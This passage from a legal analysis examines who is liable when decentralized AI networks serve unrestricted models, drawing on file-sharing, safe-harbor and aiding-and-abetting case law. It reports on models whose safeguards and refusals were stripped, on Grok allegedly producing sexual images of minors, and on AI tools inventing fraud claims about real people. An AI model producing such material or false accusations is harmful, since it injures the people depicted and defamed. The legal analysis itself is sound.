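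In *Kazaa goes the way of Grokster?*, Giblin-Chen and Davison (2006) called the Kazaa decision the first in Australia to suggest that a court may prohibit a product with lawful uses because buyers can also use it to infringe. They saw the main open question as whether someone can authorize an act without having any control over it. Sharman settled in July 2006, before the appeal court had decided that question. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Kazaa Settles Piracy Suits* that the settlement was for more than $115 million.

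Japan prosecuted the programmer Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at Tokyo University, over Winny, a free file-sharing program he first released in May 2002. Winny had no central server and concealed who had sent a file. Police arrested Kaneko in May 2004, and prosecutors charged him as an accessory to two users who had shared video games and films. According to The Japan Times' *Absurd arrest rectified* (2011), a Kyoto court fined him 1.5 million yen in December 2006, an Osaka court acquitted him in October 2009, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to one on December 19, 2011.

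Each court used a different test. The Kyoto judges convicted him because he knew how people were using Winny and accepted it. In Osaka, the judges held that the author of neutral software becomes an accessory only by recommending it exclusively or mainly for unlawful use, which is close to inducement in US law. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too narrow. In the English text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, an author can be guilty without recommending anything, in either of two situations:

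- **A particular infringement:** the author knows of a specific and immediate risk that someone will infringe with the program, releases it anyway, and the infringement happens.
- **Widespread infringement:** it is highly probable that so many users will infringe that they cannot count as exceptions, and the author knows this and accepts it.

Winny met the objective half of the second test. About 40 percent of the files on the network seem to have been unauthorized copies, infringement was hard to detect, and anyone could download the program. Kaneko was acquitted because, although he knew that more and more people were using Winny to infringe, the evidence did not show that he knew how far it had gone. He had repeatedly told users not to share illegal files, and the majority believed that he was mainly interested in whether the technology would work. Justice Takehiko Otani dissented, arguing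 that Kaneko gave these warnings because he saw the danger, and then did nothing else about it.

No accurate figures on Winny's use existed in 2003. A developer whose network publishes how often people use each model would find it harder to claim ignorance, although request counts do not show how many requests were unlawful.

### Indexes and platforms

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish counterpart to isoHunt, listed torrent files and ran a server, called a tracker, that connected users. Swedish prosecutors charged four people in January 2008, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013) describes the case against two of them, Fredrik Neij and Peter Sunde. On April 17, 2009, a Stockholm court convicted both of complicity in their users' copyright crimes and sentenced each to a year in prison. They had argued that they didn't know about the particular files in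 the indictment. The court found that they must have known the site listed copyrighted works, had ignored requests to remove them, and were at least indifferent.

The appeal court confirmed the convictions in November 2010 but judged each man by his own acts. It cut Neij's sentence to ten months and Sunde's to eight, while raising the damages they owed jointly with others from about €3.3 million to about €5 million. Neij had worked on the programming and daily operation of the site. Sunde had a smaller and more varied role. He collected debts from two advertisers, helped to close an advertising contract, worked on the tracker and its database, and set up a service that spread the load between servers. People who do such work for a decentralized network may not think of themselves as running it. Sweden's Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2012, and the human rights court rejected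 the men's complaint a year later, although it accepted that the convictions restricted their freedom of expression.

The Swedish courts treated the Pirate Bay's operators as accomplices. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, went further in *Stichting Brein v Ziggo BV, XS4ALL Internet BV* (2017). Brein, a Dutch foundation that protects copyright owners, wanted two internet providers to block the site. The court held that the site itself "communicated" works to the public, which EU law reserves to the copyright owner. The operators had indexed the torrents, sorted them by genre and popularity, checked that users had chosen the right category, and deleted dead files. They did so in full knowledge of the consequences, and without their work users would have found sharing more difficult or impossible. Helping people find a work can therefore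 infringe copyright directly in the EU, with no need for a theory of secondary liability.

The court drew a limit four years later, in two German cases against YouTube and the file-hosting company Cyando. Under the CJEU's *Youtube* (2021), an operator is liable only if it plays a deliberate part in giving the public access to a work. It is not enough that users could not have shared the work without the platform. Signs of a deliberate part include helping to select the infringing material, offering tools meant for illegal sharing, and choosing a business model that encourages it. An operator is also at risk if it knows in a general way that users infringe but does not take the technical measures a reasonably diligent operator would take, or if it is warned about a particular work and fails to act quickly. The judgment applied older rules than the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which puts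 stricter duties on large sites that host users' uploads.

A gateway with a neutral catalog of models looks more like YouTube than the Pirate Bay, but it would look much more like the Pirate Bay if it sorted altered models by the film studio whose characters they generate.

Copyright owners would also have to show that the works reached a public. The CJEU excludes groups that are too small, so a picture sent only to the person who ordered it might not count. However, the court adds together people who gain access to the same work one after another. Making the picture could still infringe the separate right to copy a work.

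### People who only passed traffic along

Tobias McFadden ran a business near Munich and left its Wi-Fi without a password. Someone used the connection to share music that belonged to Sony. On September 15, 2016, the CJEU held that McFadden did not owe damages for a stranger's infringement, but that a court could order him to protect the network with a password and make him pay the costs of obtaining that order. The password was meant to deter infringement by requiring users to identify themselves to get it. The parliamentary group of Germany's Social Democrats, SPD-Fraktion (2016), pointed out that the court's adviser had considered such a duty disproportionate.

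German law already had a rule for people in McFadden's position, called *Störerhaftung*, which Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, restated in *Dead Island* (2018). Anyone who willingly contributes in some way to the violation of a right such as copyright, without being a perpetrator or an accomplice, may have to help stop it if they neglected a precaution that a court could reasonably expect. This applies even if they did not intend the infringement or know of it. They face an order to act and may have to pay the cost of the warning letter, but they do not owe damages for the infringement.

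The defendant in *Dead Island* ran five open Wi-Fi hotspots and two Tor exits. Tor, a network of volunteers' computers, hides who is visiting a website by passing encrypted traffic through several relays. The last relay, the exit, connects to the website, so the website receives the exit's address instead of the user's. In January 2013 someone offered the computer game *Dead Island* for download through the defendant's connection. He had received two warnings about file sharing in 2011.

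The judges never determined whether the game had gone through the Wi-Fi or through Tor, because he was liable either way under the law of the time. The lower courts had found that he could have blocked file-sharing software at the exit without unreasonable trouble, but he had not. He had to take this precaution from the start if he ran the exit privately, but only after a warning if he ran it as a business, because an earlier duty might make the business unworkable. The warning did not have to concern the same game, since the block would work against file sharing in general. By that logic, an unpaid AI Horde volunteer would have to take precautions earlier than a paid Chutes miner.

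The defendant had to pay €651.80 for the warning letter. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the order to prevent further sharing, because in October 2017 Germany had abolished such claims against people who merely provide access. Copyright owners can instead demand that an access provider block something specific, if they have no other remedy and the block is proportionate. The statute mentioned only Wi-Fi, but the court extended the remedy to Tor exits and other wired connections because EU law requires some remedy against intermediaries. It then sent the case back so that the game's owner could say what it wanted blocked. The court added that a connection might be ordered closed in an extreme case.

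DNS blocking is a remedy of last resort in Germany. According to the published summary of a Munich appeal ruling, *Kein Anspruch gegen den Internetzugangsprovider auf DNS-Blocking* (2024), copyright owners must show that they could not reasonably have taken legal action against those more closely involved, if necessary through urgent proceedings abroad. Under a similar rule for AI networks, claimants would have to pursue the gateway before the node operators. The German blocking claim also covers only intellectual property, so it would not help the victim of a fake nude picture.

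The best-known criminal case about a relay is hard to use because accounts of it conflict. Police in Graz, Austria, searched the home of a Tor exit operator in November 2012, and on June 30, 2014, a criminal court sentenced him to three months in prison with three years' probation. Husovec (2014), in *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator*, relied on an Austrian news site and reported that the operator had aided the distribution of CSAM by running the exit. But a Tor volunteer in Graz who had followed the local newspapers wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court* (2014) that running an exit is legal in Austria and was not the reason for the conviction.

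The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the first version and then added a correction. A reader's comment under his post *Legal Attacks Against Tor* (Schneier, 2014) cites the newspaper *Der Standard* as reporting that the man had offered to host such material and had recommended Tor for spreading it. If that is right, the case concerns what he told other people and is little guide to how courts treat people who run relays. He reportedly did not want to appeal, so no higher court clarified the point.

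### Computing an answer instead of relaying it

German law protects people who pass on others' information only if they did not start the transmission, choose its recipient, or select or change its contents. A Tor exit relay forwards what it receives unchanged, but a node operator's machine receives a sentence and sends back a new picture. Even a Petals volunteer's machine changes the numbers it receives. A node operator therefore can't simply rely on the relay operator's defense.

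The Dutch judges' reasoning is also harder to apply to image models. They could attribute the infringement to Kazaa's users because they had the songs and sent them to one another. The user of an image model has only a description, and the node makes the copy, if there is one.

The node operator can answer that a person may be passive even when their machine is not. A Chutes miner can neither read the prompt nor substitute another model. The CJEU looks for a deliberate role in giving access, and the miner's role is hardly more deliberate than a Tor volunteer's. The argument is weaker for AI Horde volunteers, who decide which models to host. A volunteer who picks a model because it refuses nothing has made a choice about content that a relay operator never has to make.

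The Bundesgerichtshof has since asked the CJEU about an intermediate case in *Content Delivery Network* (2025), which concerns companies that keep temporary copies of websites on their own servers so that pages load faster. These companies do more than relay, but unlike a node operator, they still deliver something that a customer supplied.

The available precautions would also differ. The man in *Dead Island* could block a whole category of traffic without reading any of it. The nearest equivalent for a node operator is to stop hosting a particular model. That is easy in AI Horde, but a Chutes miner might have to leave the network. Anything more selective requires inspecting prompts or outputs.

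Copyright owners found the Tor exit because its internet address was visible in the file-sharing network. A generated picture normally does not show which machine produced it, so a victim can warn only the gateway. If a node operator has a duty only after being warned, it may therefore never have one.

### Prompts the operator cannot read

Encryption prevents an operator from knowing about a particular request. This matters in EU law because, under the *YouTube* ruling, a hosting platform loses its safe harbor for users' infringements only if it knows of specific illegal acts. But under the same ruling, general knowledge counts toward a finding that the operator itself infringed. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube/Cyando* (2021) notes the apparent contradiction and concludes that general awareness is not enough without other signs of deliberate involvement. A gateway operator that cannot read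 prompts may still know what its customers want from a model it advertises as unrestricted.

The criminal cases support the same conclusion. Sweden convicted the Pirate Bay's operators without proof that they knew of the particular files, and Japan's second test depends on what an author knew about users in general. Encryption would not defeat either approach. It could even hurt the defendant, as it did Aimster in Chicago. The Japanese judges treated the difficulty of detecting infringement as one of the facts that made infringement probable, though they also credited Kaneko with designing Winny 2 so that others could easily identify people who started discussions. In *Dead Island*, the Bundesgerichtshof left open whether Tor's anonymity called for stricter duties.

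Not knowing about an infringement protects a platform much less once it has been warned. In *I ZR 135/18* (2022), the Bundesgerichtshof held that a platform that receives a warning must block the infringing file, block similar infringing files already on the platform, and take precautions against new ones. A gateway operator that cannot search its prompts for similar requests would have to withdraw the model or close the customer's account. A court is unlikely to accept that inability as an excuse, because the operator chose the design.

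Miners have a better case than the gateway. They did not design the encryption, and one of its purposes is to protect users from them. A prosecutor would need other evidence of what a miner knew, such as messages in which the miner recommended the network for illegal material, as the Austrian operator reportedly did with Tor.

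## Do the safe harbors for online intermediaries cover a network that generates content?

Safe harbors could protect the parts of a network that carry or store other people's material, such as users' prompts and models made elsewhere. A model's reply is harder to classify because it does not exist until a node computes it. The United States has one main safe harbor for copyright and another for most other civil claims, while the EU has a single set of rules for both.

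### What each safe harbor covers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a website that helps create a text loses its protection for that text, even when a user wrote part of it. Otherwise, a website is usually protected even if it ignored complaints about a user's defamatory post.

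Section 512 of the Copyright Act came with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 and applies only to copyright. It protects four activities:

- acting as a conduit, which means carrying material automatically between points the user specifies, without selecting or changing it
- caching, or keeping temporary copies of material that someone else put online
- storing material at a user's direction, if the provider does not know that it infringes and removes it promptly after a valid notice
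- linking to infringing material elsewhere, on similar conditions

A provider must also have a policy of ending service to repeat infringers and carry it out reasonably. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cox lost this safe harbor in an earlier case because its policy was inadequate. A gateway that requires only a username to open an account would have a similar problem, because a banned user can return under a new name.

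Articles 4 to 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 protect conduits, caches and hosts against liability for nearly every kind of illegal content. A conduit must meet the same conditions as a relay under German law, so it may not choose the recipient or change the information. A host is protected only for information that it stores at the request of the user who provided it. It loses the protection if it knows the content is illegal and does not act quickly to remove it. The DSA has no separate exemption for linking.

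### Whose content is a model's output?

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found that section 230 protection varies with the design of the AI system. A system that only quotes existing web pages resembles a search engine, and courts have protected the snippets that search engines generate automatically. A model that writes new text in response to a prompt will usually have no protection. Systems that look up web pages and paraphrase them fall in between, because they may add claims that none of the pages contain.

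Even an exact quotation can fall outside section 230 if the system changes its meaning. Henderson and colleagues mention a system that, when asked what to do during a seizure, quoted a medical page's list of what not to do.

The unrestricted models on these networks generate new text or pictures, which puts them near the unprotected end. The words "in part" also help the victim, who does not have to show that the operator was the only author. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI can now write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content. Those verbs come from the statute's list of what protected software may do. Two of the law's drafters have also suggested that it does not cover generative AI.

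An operator could reply that a model only recombines what other people wrote in its training data. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have seen or heard before, and nobody thinks that excuses libel. The point is a good one, though the article's author represents a man who is suing Google over its chatbots' statements.

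The operator has a better argument if the unlawful part came from the user. The statute's list also includes software that can "organize, reorganize, or translate content". In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered whether the service had contributed the material that made the content unlawful. Henderson and colleagues accept that a model that reuses material from the user's prompt behaves more like an ordinary platform.

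Suppose a user asks a model to translate a letter that falsely accuses a dentist of fraud. The accusation is the user's, so the operator has a reasonable claim to protection under section 230. If the user asks only for a letter of complaint and the model invents a criminal conviction, the false statement comes from the model. With a fake nude picture, the user supplies the photograph and the idea, and the model supplies the naked body. Both contributions make the picture harmful, so the operator would probably lose its protection, and the user would remain liable too.

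Training can also affect whether a safe harbor applies. The output looks more like the company's own speech when the company hires people to write example answers than when it uses ratings from ordinary users. Henderson and colleagues point out that hiring writers is safer technically, so a company that trains its model more carefully may weaken its legal protection. Removing the model's refusals would not restore that protection, because the altered model still generates new content.

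### Rulings and bills on section 230

A federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, addressed this question in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock that scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. The investors said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images for advertisements. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about weekly returns of 10 percent, it added a promise of steady income from a "proven system."

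Judge Seeborg held that Meta had plausibly created some of the false statements itself, so section 230 did not justify dismissing the case. Tushnet (2026) recounts in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Meta argued its tools were neutral and the scammers had provided all the offensive content. The judge answered that a service may structure what users provide but may not create the information. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, call the ruling unprecedented.

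On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers had made. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that section 230 may still cover a model that repeats existing material word for word, but not one that produces something new.

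In June, Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case because a federal securities statute bars state-law suits of this kind. Their argument that Meta had made false statements overcame Meta's section 230 defense but also brought the case under that statute.

*Bouck* also bears on what a gateway's operator knows. Seeborg thought a jury could find that Meta learned of the fraud when the scammers asked its tool for the advertisements, or when its automated review checked the advertisements. Tushnet objects that this penalizes a company for using automated review rather than none. Under Seeborg's reasoning, an operator whose software screens readable prompts could acquire knowledge that an operator handling encrypted prompts would not. Section 230 does protect a provider that blocks objectionable material in good faith, so users would have trouble suing a gateway's operator for refusing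 their requests.

Other AI companies have not relied on section 230 where one might expect it. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false accusations by its chatbots, Google's three grounds for dismissal were damages, publication and actual malice. The judge rejected the motion in July (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not raised section 230 in a suit over harm to a user either, according to Fortune (2025). A company may leave out a defense for tactical reasons, but it would be odd to leave out one it expected to succeed.

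The way many plaintiffs frame their claims also avoids the question. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that courts have let several chatbot suits proceed as complaints about a product's design or a company's duty of care. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, writes that a suit by three teenagers against xAI over sexual images from its chatbot Grok could test section 230 more directly.

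Congress could settle the question by legislation. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from section 230's protection. Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. Henderson and colleagues see the bill as a sign that the existing law might protect AI, since otherwise the bill would be unnecessary. In testimony for *Liability or Deniability?*, the Senate Commerce Committee's March 2026 hearing on section 230's thirtieth anniversary, one witness asked whether Congress would repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with section 230.

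### A German ruling on the Digital Services Act

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected a similar defense under EU law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to fraud. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, some of the claims did not appear on any page the summaries cited. Google argued that it was a host under the DSA. The court said Google could not be a passive host of text its own AI had generated, and ordered it to stop repeating the claims.

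One of the court's reasons was that Google alone controls the technology. A gateway that serves someone else's open-weight model could argue that it controls much less, although it still decides which models to offer. The court also reasoned that if Google were only an intermediary, nobody might be responsible, because the publishers could not sue the cited websites over claims those sites had never made. This reason weakens the gateway's case, since a decentralized network could easily leave nobody responsible too. The ruling is from a lower court and is not final. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal.

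### When one party runs the model and another delivers the reply

Google and Meta ran the systems they offered. In a decentralized network, a node operator's machine may produce the reply while the gateway only delivers it. If the reply is the node operator's content, the gateway's operator can argue that it comes from "another information content provider", an argument OpenAI can't make about ChatGPT.

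Henderson and colleagues give the gateway some support in a footnote about HuggingFace Chat, a chat service that offered only models made by others. They thought the host was probably immune, though the models' creators might not be. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article. A model's creator never sees the request, while the host runs the model that generates the answer. A court could just as easily hold the host partly responsible.

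Chutes would have particular difficulty claiming a safe harbor for its confidential models, because it chooses the catalog, controls the software on the miners' machines and charges the user. AI Horde's dispatcher has a better case because the volunteers choose which models to host.

The miners at Chutes could also argue that they are not "responsible" for creating the information, as the statute puts it, because a miner who can neither read the prompt nor change the model has done little more than supply a computer. Courts do not usually treat a company that rents out servers as the creator of what its customers' programs write. If a court accepted both this argument and the gateway's, each could blame the other. The Munich judges were unwilling to leave claimants in that position.

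### Applying the rules to each part of a network

A network also handles prompts, model files and information about its nodes. As the table shows, the safe harbors are more likely to cover this material than the output, but it less often causes the harm.

| | Section 230 | Section 512 (copyright only) | DSA, Articles 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User's prompt** | Yes. The user wrote it. | Probably, if the service stores it for the user. Conduit protection is doubtful because the network picks the node. | Probably, as hosting. Conduit protection is doubtful for the same reason. |
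| **Stored weights** | Probably, for a library or node that stores someone else's model. Not for the person who altered it. | Yes, for a library that meets the conditions. Probably not for a gateway or node operator who chose the model, since no user directed the storage. | Yes, for a library without knowledge of illegal content. Probably not for a gateway or node operator who chose the model. |
| **Generated output** | Probably not for whoever runs the model, who helps create the reply. Arguable for a gateway that only delivers it. | No for the node, because generating is not a protected activity. Doubtful for the gateway, because the user does not specify the node. | Probably not for whoever runs the model. Doubtful for a gateway that selects the model. |
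| **Listing or routing of nodes** | Probably, for a list that node operators supply. Less certain for recommendations. | Poor fit. A node normally holds no infringing output when the gateway sends it a request. | Possibly, as hosting of information that node operators supply. Routing has no category of its own. |

The last row matters most for a network like Petals, which depends on a shared directory. A directory entry is harmless in itself, and a victim would complain about the picture the listed machines produced. Someone who only helps maintain the directory has a good argument that others created that picture.

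A gateway takes on more risk when its software recommends models, for example by steering a teenager toward one that encourages self-harm. Courts have split over similar claims about social media, according to Quinn Emanuel. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighboring states let some claims proceed because a personalized feed may be the platform's own product. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in 2025. A gateway company in Delaware therefore has more reason to be careful about what it promotes than one in New York.

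### Libraries of models

Model libraries such as Hugging Face have the best claim to protection, because other people upload the weights. If the reasoning in the footnote about HuggingFace Chat is right, it applies even more strongly to a library, which does not have to run the model.

In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that accused Google of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found the claims barred by section 230 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. A library that hosts an altered model is in much the same position as a store that hosts an outside developer's app, and it has probably made fewer promises about safety.

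The library could lose this advantage if it did more than store models. Many libraries could add a button that lets visitors try a model on the library's own servers, and the library would be in the same position as a gateway for those replies. If its staff altered a model or wrote the description advertising it for fake nudes, they would have helped create that material.

For copyright claims, the library can use the storage rule in section 512. A developer might complain that someone uploaded its model without a license, or a novelist might claim that the weights contain a copy of their book. In either case, the library would have to remove the file after a valid notice to keep its safe harbor. Whether weights are a copy of the works used in training is a separate dispute. A woman whose face appears in a model's output could use this notice procedure only if she owned the copyright in something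 the model copied, such as a photograph she took of herself.

Under the DSA, much depends on what makes a model illegal content. An unrestricted model has lawful uses, so a complaint that it refuses nothing would not normally show that hosting it is unlawful. A complaint that somebody trained a model to produce nude pictures of one named woman would be much more serious. Once the library knew of such a model, the library would have to act quickly or lose its exemption for hosting it.

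### Liability that the safe harbors leave in place

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, and it specifically mentions the statutes on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. A gateway or node operator charged with a federal CSAM offense could not use section 230 as a defense, even if another person had supplied every image. States may enforce laws that are consistent with section 230, but it overrides state laws that are not.

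Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property claims, so a network sued by a film studio for copyright infringement would have to rely on section 512 or contest the claim on its merits. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes state laws that let people control the commercial use of their likeness, which could matter to an actor whose face appears in a network's advertisements.

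Section 512 does not protect an operator against a claim for defamation or a fake nude picture. In copyright cases, an operator who fails to qualify for a safe harbor is not automatically liable, as *Cox* confirmed. But one who is liable may owe statutory damages, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Even a provider that qualifies may face a limited injunction, such as an order to close an infringer's account.

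The EU exemptions also allow injunctions, as in McFadden's case over his open Wi-Fi. In the Munich case, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, and its managers could be detained.

A safe harbor can also come too late to spare a defendant the cost of a lawsuit. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it section 230 immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that small services will now have to pay for long lawsuits that section 230 should have prevented. Meta can afford such a lawsuit, but a non-profit like Haidra, which runs AI Horde, might have to settle or close before an appeals court considered its defense.

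## Who can be liable when an unrestricted model produces illegal or dangerous output?

Outside copyright, liability depends first on whether the output is illegal in itself or becomes part of a crime only when somebody uses it. A sexual image of a real child is illegal in itself. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn explained in the *Moderated Content* podcast episode *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* that the federal ban covers photographs of real abuse, innocent photographs of an identifiable child that someone has altered to be sexual, and computer-generated images that viewers cannot tell from real abuse. The ban is constitutionally doubtful for images of children who do not exist, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar ban in 2002. Prosecutors could use a separate law on obscene images of children, but they would have to persuade a jury that the image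 is obscene.

Text differs from abuse images because in the United States it is usually lawful to write a sample phishing email, a piece of attack code or an account of how a weapon works. The federal law on instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction, for example, applies only to people who intend the instructions to be used for a violent federal crime, or who give them to someone they know intends to use them for one. An operator whose model writes a scam letter is therefore usually an accomplice at most, while an operator who knows their machine is making an abuse image may have committed the offense personally.

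### Aiding and abetting in civil cases

The leading American case on the liability of helpers is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal antiterrorism law. They said the companies knew the group had used their platforms for years to recruit and raise money, but removed too little of its content. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies.

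A plaintiff must show that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help with the wrong itself. Strong evidence of help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa. The Court took this approach from a 1983 case about a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglary business. When he killed a man during a break-in she hadn't known about, she was liable for the death because she had spent five years helping to run the business.

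Twitter's connection to the nightclub attack was much weaker. It gave Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and its software recommended the group's posts like any others. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, quotes the Court's standard as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." The justices left room for a different result where a company sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a known wrongdoer amounts to taking part. Plaintiffs will probably argue that some unrestricted models are that dangerous.

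In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to physical products. Mexico sued American gun makers for supplying dealers who sold to cartel traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that they had aided and abetted the illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, found the complaint too general because it did not identify particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. Failing to police dealers did not count as participating in their illegal sales. Guns with Spanish names might appeal to cartel members, but they also appealed to lawful buyers. Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the defendant in a 1943 case, a drug company that had given a small-town doctor discounts on enormous orders of morphine.

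A gateway operator that offers every customer the same catalog has a good defense under both rulings, even if it knows that some customers commit fraud. Its defense is weaker once it knows which customer is doing so. If the police tell the company that a particular customer is writing scam letters to pensioners, and it keeps serving and charging that customer, it resembles the morphine supplier, who also knew which customer was the problem, even though its service is still an ordinary one. Both rulings interpreted federal statutes, so a state court could apply a looser test in an ordinary injury case.

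### What prosecutors have to prove

Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), an accomplice must take some active step toward the offense and intend to help bring it about, so knowing about the crime is generally not enough for a criminal conviction. Just Security compares two prosecutions to show what evidence of intent looks like.

Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. According to prosecutors, its staff edited explicit wording out of these advertisements, taught advertisers how to get past the site's rules, and limited the number of reports they sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of online child abuse. The chief executive pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three other officers.

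FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from two federal agencies and Congress. It treated the pharmacies like its other customers. The government dropped the charges four days into the trial without explaining why, so the case is weaker evidence of the law than a ruling would be.

Just Security expects prosecutors to look for similar signs in AI cases, such as a company deliberately configuring a model to bypass safety filters. That example could cover any unrestricted model. A company that sells mainly to security testers could argue that it had a lawful reason, but a gateway operator that gave customers tips on making convincing fake identity papers would look much more like Backpage.

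Federal policy has recently favored developers. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He was discussing cryptocurrency but added that the law is the same for every technology. His speech does not bind state prosecutors or a later administration.

Some crimes require only recklessness, which could matter if a model's instructions led to a death. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, but a California jury convicted a woman whose dogs killed her neighbor after she had ignored about 30 incidents in which they were violent or out of control. To be convicted, a developer would probably need to have ignored equally specific warnings.

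### How German criminal law could apply

Intent is easier to prove under German law, where it can be enough that a person saw a risk and consciously accepted it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for people who provide image models that others use to make CSAM.

In the study's basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and uses it at home to make realistic CSAM. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards during training but has no contact with the model after the download. Other scenarios change one feature at a time, such as who last altered the model, whether it ran on the provider's servers and what the terms of use said. Computer scientists wrote the scenarios and checked that they were technically realistic. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and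 two legal scholars analyzed them separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

Under German law, a user who generates illegal images with a model commits the main offense. Generating images is not a crime if they are artistic rather than realistic and the user does not intend to spread them. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but carelessness alone is not enough. Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so in a company the risk falls on its legal representative rather than its programmers.

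An open-source developer's liability depends largely on the model's safeguards. A charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely if they were state of the art when the user gained access, which for open weights means the day of the download. If the safeguards were missing or outdated by then, a court may conclude that the developer accepted the risk. A developer who publishes a well-protected model could therefore face a growing legal risk just by leaving it in a public model library as its safeguards become outdated.

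When a third party alters a model, responsibility moves mainly to whoever altered it last, because the original developer is further from the crime. The original developer can still be liable. Someone who strips the safeguards from an image model and publishes the result is the most exposed to liability, because they were the last to alter the model and they left it unprotected.

Providers who run a model on their own servers can learn how people use it, and once they know of CSAM they have to act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise them to remove the images, improve the safeguards and, if necessary, shut the service down. A provider who knowingly lets users share CSAM may be aiding its distribution, and one who knowingly sells user histories containing it may be the main offender. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still recommend hosting a model rather than releasing it for download, because a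 host can intervene.

Terms of use that forbid CSAM offer no protection, and the team thinks such terms could even help prove that the provider foresaw and accepted the risk. The second claim is hard to accept because almost every service bans CSAM, so a ban is poor evidence of what any one provider was willing to tolerate. Moving abroad offers no protection either, because Germany can prosecute CSAM offenses even when they happen elsewhere and involve no Germans.

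The study is four lawyers' interpretation of the law. Two of them work for an office that could bring such cases, and the four knew of no pending prosecution of a generative AI provider. An earlier German case is another reason for caution. In 1998, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach CSAM through its internet service, but a higher court overturned the conviction the next year. The study's scenarios do not include a gateway that passes requests to independent node operators, so they do not show how a court would divide responsibility between the gateway and the operators.

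### Doe v. xAI and the other Grok lawsuits

Victims in the United States have started suing the companies behind image models. Most of the cases concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The rulings reported so far deal only with procedure, so the claims below about the companies' conduct are allegations unless stated otherwise.

On March 16, 2026, three young people from Tennessee sued xAI in federal court in San José, California, over sexual images made from photographs of them as minors. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which one of their law firms filed, contains 13 claims:

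- Three rely on Masha's Law, which lets people sue over CSAM that shows them as minors. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing it.
- One relies on a trafficking statute that covers anyone who knowingly profits from taking part in a venture that they should have known was breaking that law.
- Nine rely on state law, including negligence, defective design, public nuisance and the commercial use of a person's likeness.

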